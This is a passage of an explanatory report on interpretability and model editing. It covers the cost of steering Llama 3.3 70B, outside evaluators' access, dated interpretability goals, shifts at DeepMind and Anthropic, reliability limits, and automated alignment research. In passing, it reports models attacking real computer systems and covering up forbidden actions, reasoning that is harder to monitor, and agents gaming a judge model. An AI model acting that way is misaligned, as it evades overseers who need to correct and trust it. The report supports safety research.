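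OpenAI has since shown more interest in this kind of work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer while staff were trying to explain the security breaches. Goodfire stayed independent, but in November it agreed to place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

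### Storage, shared servers and updates

Meta publishes the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, which makes it convenient for estimating how much computation and storage an edit needs. Its residual stream has 8,192 entries, and it performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, about two for each weight. An SAE stores two directions of that length for each feature, one for reading the feature and one for writing it back. A dictionary with 30 million features, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would contain about 490 billion numbers for one layer of Llama, seven times as many as the model has. A dictionary for Amodei's billion concepts would need 16 trillion.

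The table estimates what different additions would cost at two bytes per number.

| Addition to Llama 3.3 70B | Extra storage | Extra computation per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cap on one direction in each of 16 layers | 0.26 megabytes | Less than 0.001% |
| Reading all 30 million features at one layer | 980 gigabytes | About 350% |
| A second copy of the model with edited weights | 140 gigabytes | None |

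These figures leave out the time a server spends moving data, which can matter more than the arithmetic. Someone who has already chosen a feature can usually clamp it without computing the others, so most of the computation goes into searching through features or monitoring many at once.

Steering is more awkward when many users share a model. A server processes tokens from many conversations together, so it can add a different vector for each user only if its software supports this without slowing everyone down. Servers also save intermediate results for text that many conversations share, such as a long system prompt. Capping activations at every token, as Lu and colleagues did, changes these results, so steered and unsteered conversations can't share them. In Llama 3.3 70B, a second set of results for a 10,000-token prompt takes about 3.3 gigabytes of fast memory that the server could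 otherwise use for more conversations.

A weight edit adds no such overhead if every user gets the same edit. A customer who wants a different edit needs a separate copy of the model or a small add-on to the weights, such as a LoRA.

Each training update creates more work, because a direction found in one version of a model may not work in the next. The SAE for Mythos Preview came from a snapshot taken late in the model's training. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of targets from its safety roadmap, acknowledges that applying interpretability to a new frontier model may take longer than the time available before release.

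Simple tools, such as the vector for test awareness or a Jacobian lens, are quicker to rebuild. Some vectors still work after fine-tuning, as Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector did. Retesting an edit may take longer than rebuilding it. Ong and colleagues' method for finding side effects requires 1,920 answers per vector, each scored on 67 behaviours, and a company would have to repeat this for every edit each time it updated the model.

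### Who can reach the internals

Customers of a closed model receive its output text but not its activations, so they can't steer it, probe it or check a developer's account of an edit. A few outside organisations now have more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, these organisations may receive versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems.

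In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. A customer who wants independent evidence that an edit is safe would need a different arrangement, though the work is no less useful to OpenAI.

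In October 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released an improved Jacobian lens, with code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights are public and which anyone can study. The original lens averages over many text positions equally, although some add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, averages each group separately, and learns how much to weight each group, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so an editor can use it in place of the old lens without changing anything else. In the researchers' tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

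To trace a fault to its source in the training data, researchers need both the weights and the data, but the developers of many open models don't release the data. Ai2, a research institute, publishes its training data and code as well as its models. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used them to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test fixes that kept the general improvements from training. Outsiders couldn't do the same with a closed model, however good their tools were.

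### The dated goals

Amodei's April 2025 essay contains the best-known deadline, Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also writes that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, "a true 'MRI for AI'", within five to ten years.

Both statements are about detection. Amodei compares training to a drug, and interpretability to the scans a doctor takes before prescribing it and again afterwards to see whether it is working. A company could therefore meet the 2027 goal without being able to edit any behaviour reliably.

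It would also be hard to tell whether anyone had met the goal, because "reliably" and "most" have no agreed measure. One possible test is to plant faults in models and ask investigators to find them. Anthropic has run such an exercise, and several teams found the planted fault, some using interpretability tools. If investigators found 15 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. That would be evidence that investigators can find most planted faults, but faults that arise by themselves could be harder to find.

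In its published roadmap, Anthropic committed in February 2026 to using interpretability in its alignment assessments by 1 October, in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It was highly confident of achieving the parts of this goal that didn't involve interpretability, and moderately confident of achieving the parts that did.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. In its update, the company says interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) include such evidence. It had tested its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it intended. Anthropic doesn't specify in the update how much interpretability added to ordinary tests, although the original goal used that as its standard. The current roadmap has no interpretability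 target, and Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective.

In newer statements, researchers mostly say when they want their work to be useful, without promising a result. Anthropic's latest such statement is *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December.

| Set in | By | Period | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Amodei | By 2027 | Reliably detect most problems in models |
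| April 2025 | Amodei | 2030 to 2035 | Diagnose problems in very advanced AI |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Within about ten years, with priority for the first two to five | Contribute to the safety of AI that matches human abilities |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | By October 2026 (since retired) | Add evidence to alignment assessments |
| December 2026 | Lindsey | Immediately, or by mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Affect practical safety work |

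None of these rows includes a promise of a dependable way to edit a model. The aim of Goodfire's intentional design is the closest to this, but its results so far involve relatively simple behaviours, so they give little basis for predicting when it might handle something as broad as honesty.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, it announced that it had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, partly because it was disappointed with progress towards that goal. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning.

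The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs copy activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody knew how accurate a copy had to be or what a given improvement would let researchers do. The team learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning. But they remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as the features for familiar and unfamiliar names.

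The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a long-term safety goal and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and steering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 test as its main example because a simple vector worked better there than more complex methods. The change mostly helps people who want to edit models, because it favours studies that measure whether an edit works and compare it with a prompt, which many earlier studies did not do.

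Some researchers think the pragmatic approach to interpretability has drawbacks. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working only on plans expected to prove useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability against methods that don't need it, they will keep whatever improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The DeepMind team allows exploratory research but aims to limit each exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task to test the results on.

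According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has moved over the past year from a long-term plan to understand networks fully towards research that could affect safety work now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that companies need to find out why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

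Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training is the main alternative to editing, so if its effects are often narrow, there is more reason to develop other methods. But an edit made through training, such as preventive steering or counterfactual reflection training, could be just as narrow.

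The new priorities are detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models reason and generalise. Finding a cause is the first step of an edit, so this work should help researchers who edit models. They could also find that the best remedy is to change the training data rather than the internals.

### How much reliability to expect

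Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for very powerful AI. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable", and now expects neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to provide such safeguards without a major breakthrough. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious version of interpretability, which was the field's original goal, is "probably dead".

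The tools miss features and make errors when they copy a network's activity. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't easily measure how much the tools miss. Besides some tidy mechanisms, models seem to contain many small, messy rules that apply only in special cases. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations in ways the tools can't read.

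Proving that a model lacks a mechanism, such as a circuit for deception, is harder still, because researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule deception out.

Nanda therefore recommends using several imperfect methods together. If each misses 20% of problems and their failures are unrelated, two would miss 4%, and it would take five to get below 0.1%. If they all miss the same problems, five are no better than one. A probe is most valuable when it catches problems that reading the model's text doesn't, even if it is no more accurate overall.

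Amodei responds that the field has moved quickly and doesn't have to succeed completely to be useful. A year before the essay, researchers couldn't trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it, but by April 2025 they could. Each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

The neuron studies of 2026 give optimists some newer evidence by suggesting that the basic parts of a network are easier to describe than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire and formerly at OpenAI, argued for this view at length in October, and drew both praise and scepticism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

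Neurons that are easier to interpret would address some of Nanda's objections, because researchers could find more of a network's mechanisms without the errors of a learned dictionary. But researchers couldn't prove that a mechanism is absent, because they could describe every neuron and still miss a path.

The argument applies only partly to editing. A team can show that an edit changed its target by running the model and measuring the result, without understanding everything inside it. But showing that the edit changed nothing else also requires proving an absence. Editing is therefore more practical where a missed side effect would do limited harm, such as in a chatbot's tone, than where a single failure would be a disaster.

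### AI agents as researchers

AI agents could shorten these timetables if they can do much of the research themselves. The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from a neighbouring field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the benchmark scores to improve its next attempt.

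The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original score and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a score from 60% to 90% would close three-quarters of the gap. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

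The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports in its summary that the fixes for all ten faults left general capabilities intact. The comparison with people is less decisive than it sounds, because it sets the agents' best methods against what people could do in one working day.

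This research was on training and didn't require understanding the models' internals. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks can measure success. They contrast this work with tasks where people have to judge the result and may miss an error. Interpretability includes both kinds of work. An agent can test whether a steering vector changes a behaviour, but no benchmark can measure whether an explanation of a whole network is complete.

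Agents should therefore help find edits sooner than they help us understand models. The few direct results fit this. GPT-6 Astra wrote a weight edit that worked, but Claude Opus 4.7 did only moderately better than chance at predicting which of several similar features would change an answer. An agent can make up for poor predictions by testing every candidate, if each test takes little compute.

An agent that tries thousands of edits against the same tests will find some that pass by luck or by exploiting a weakness in the judge model. The people running it therefore need to withhold some tests from it and use more tests as the number of attempts grows.

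Checking could also limit how much time agents save. Suppose, using invented proportions, that finding and trying out edits takes 70% of a project and independent checking takes the other 30%. If agents make the first part ten times faster and the second no faster, the project takes 37% of its original time. Five years of work would then take a little under two years, rather than six months.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields that include AI itself. Nanda considers this possibility the main reason to be unsure of any forecast about interpretability. These systems would also speed up the development of new models, each of which needs its own directions, tests and edits.
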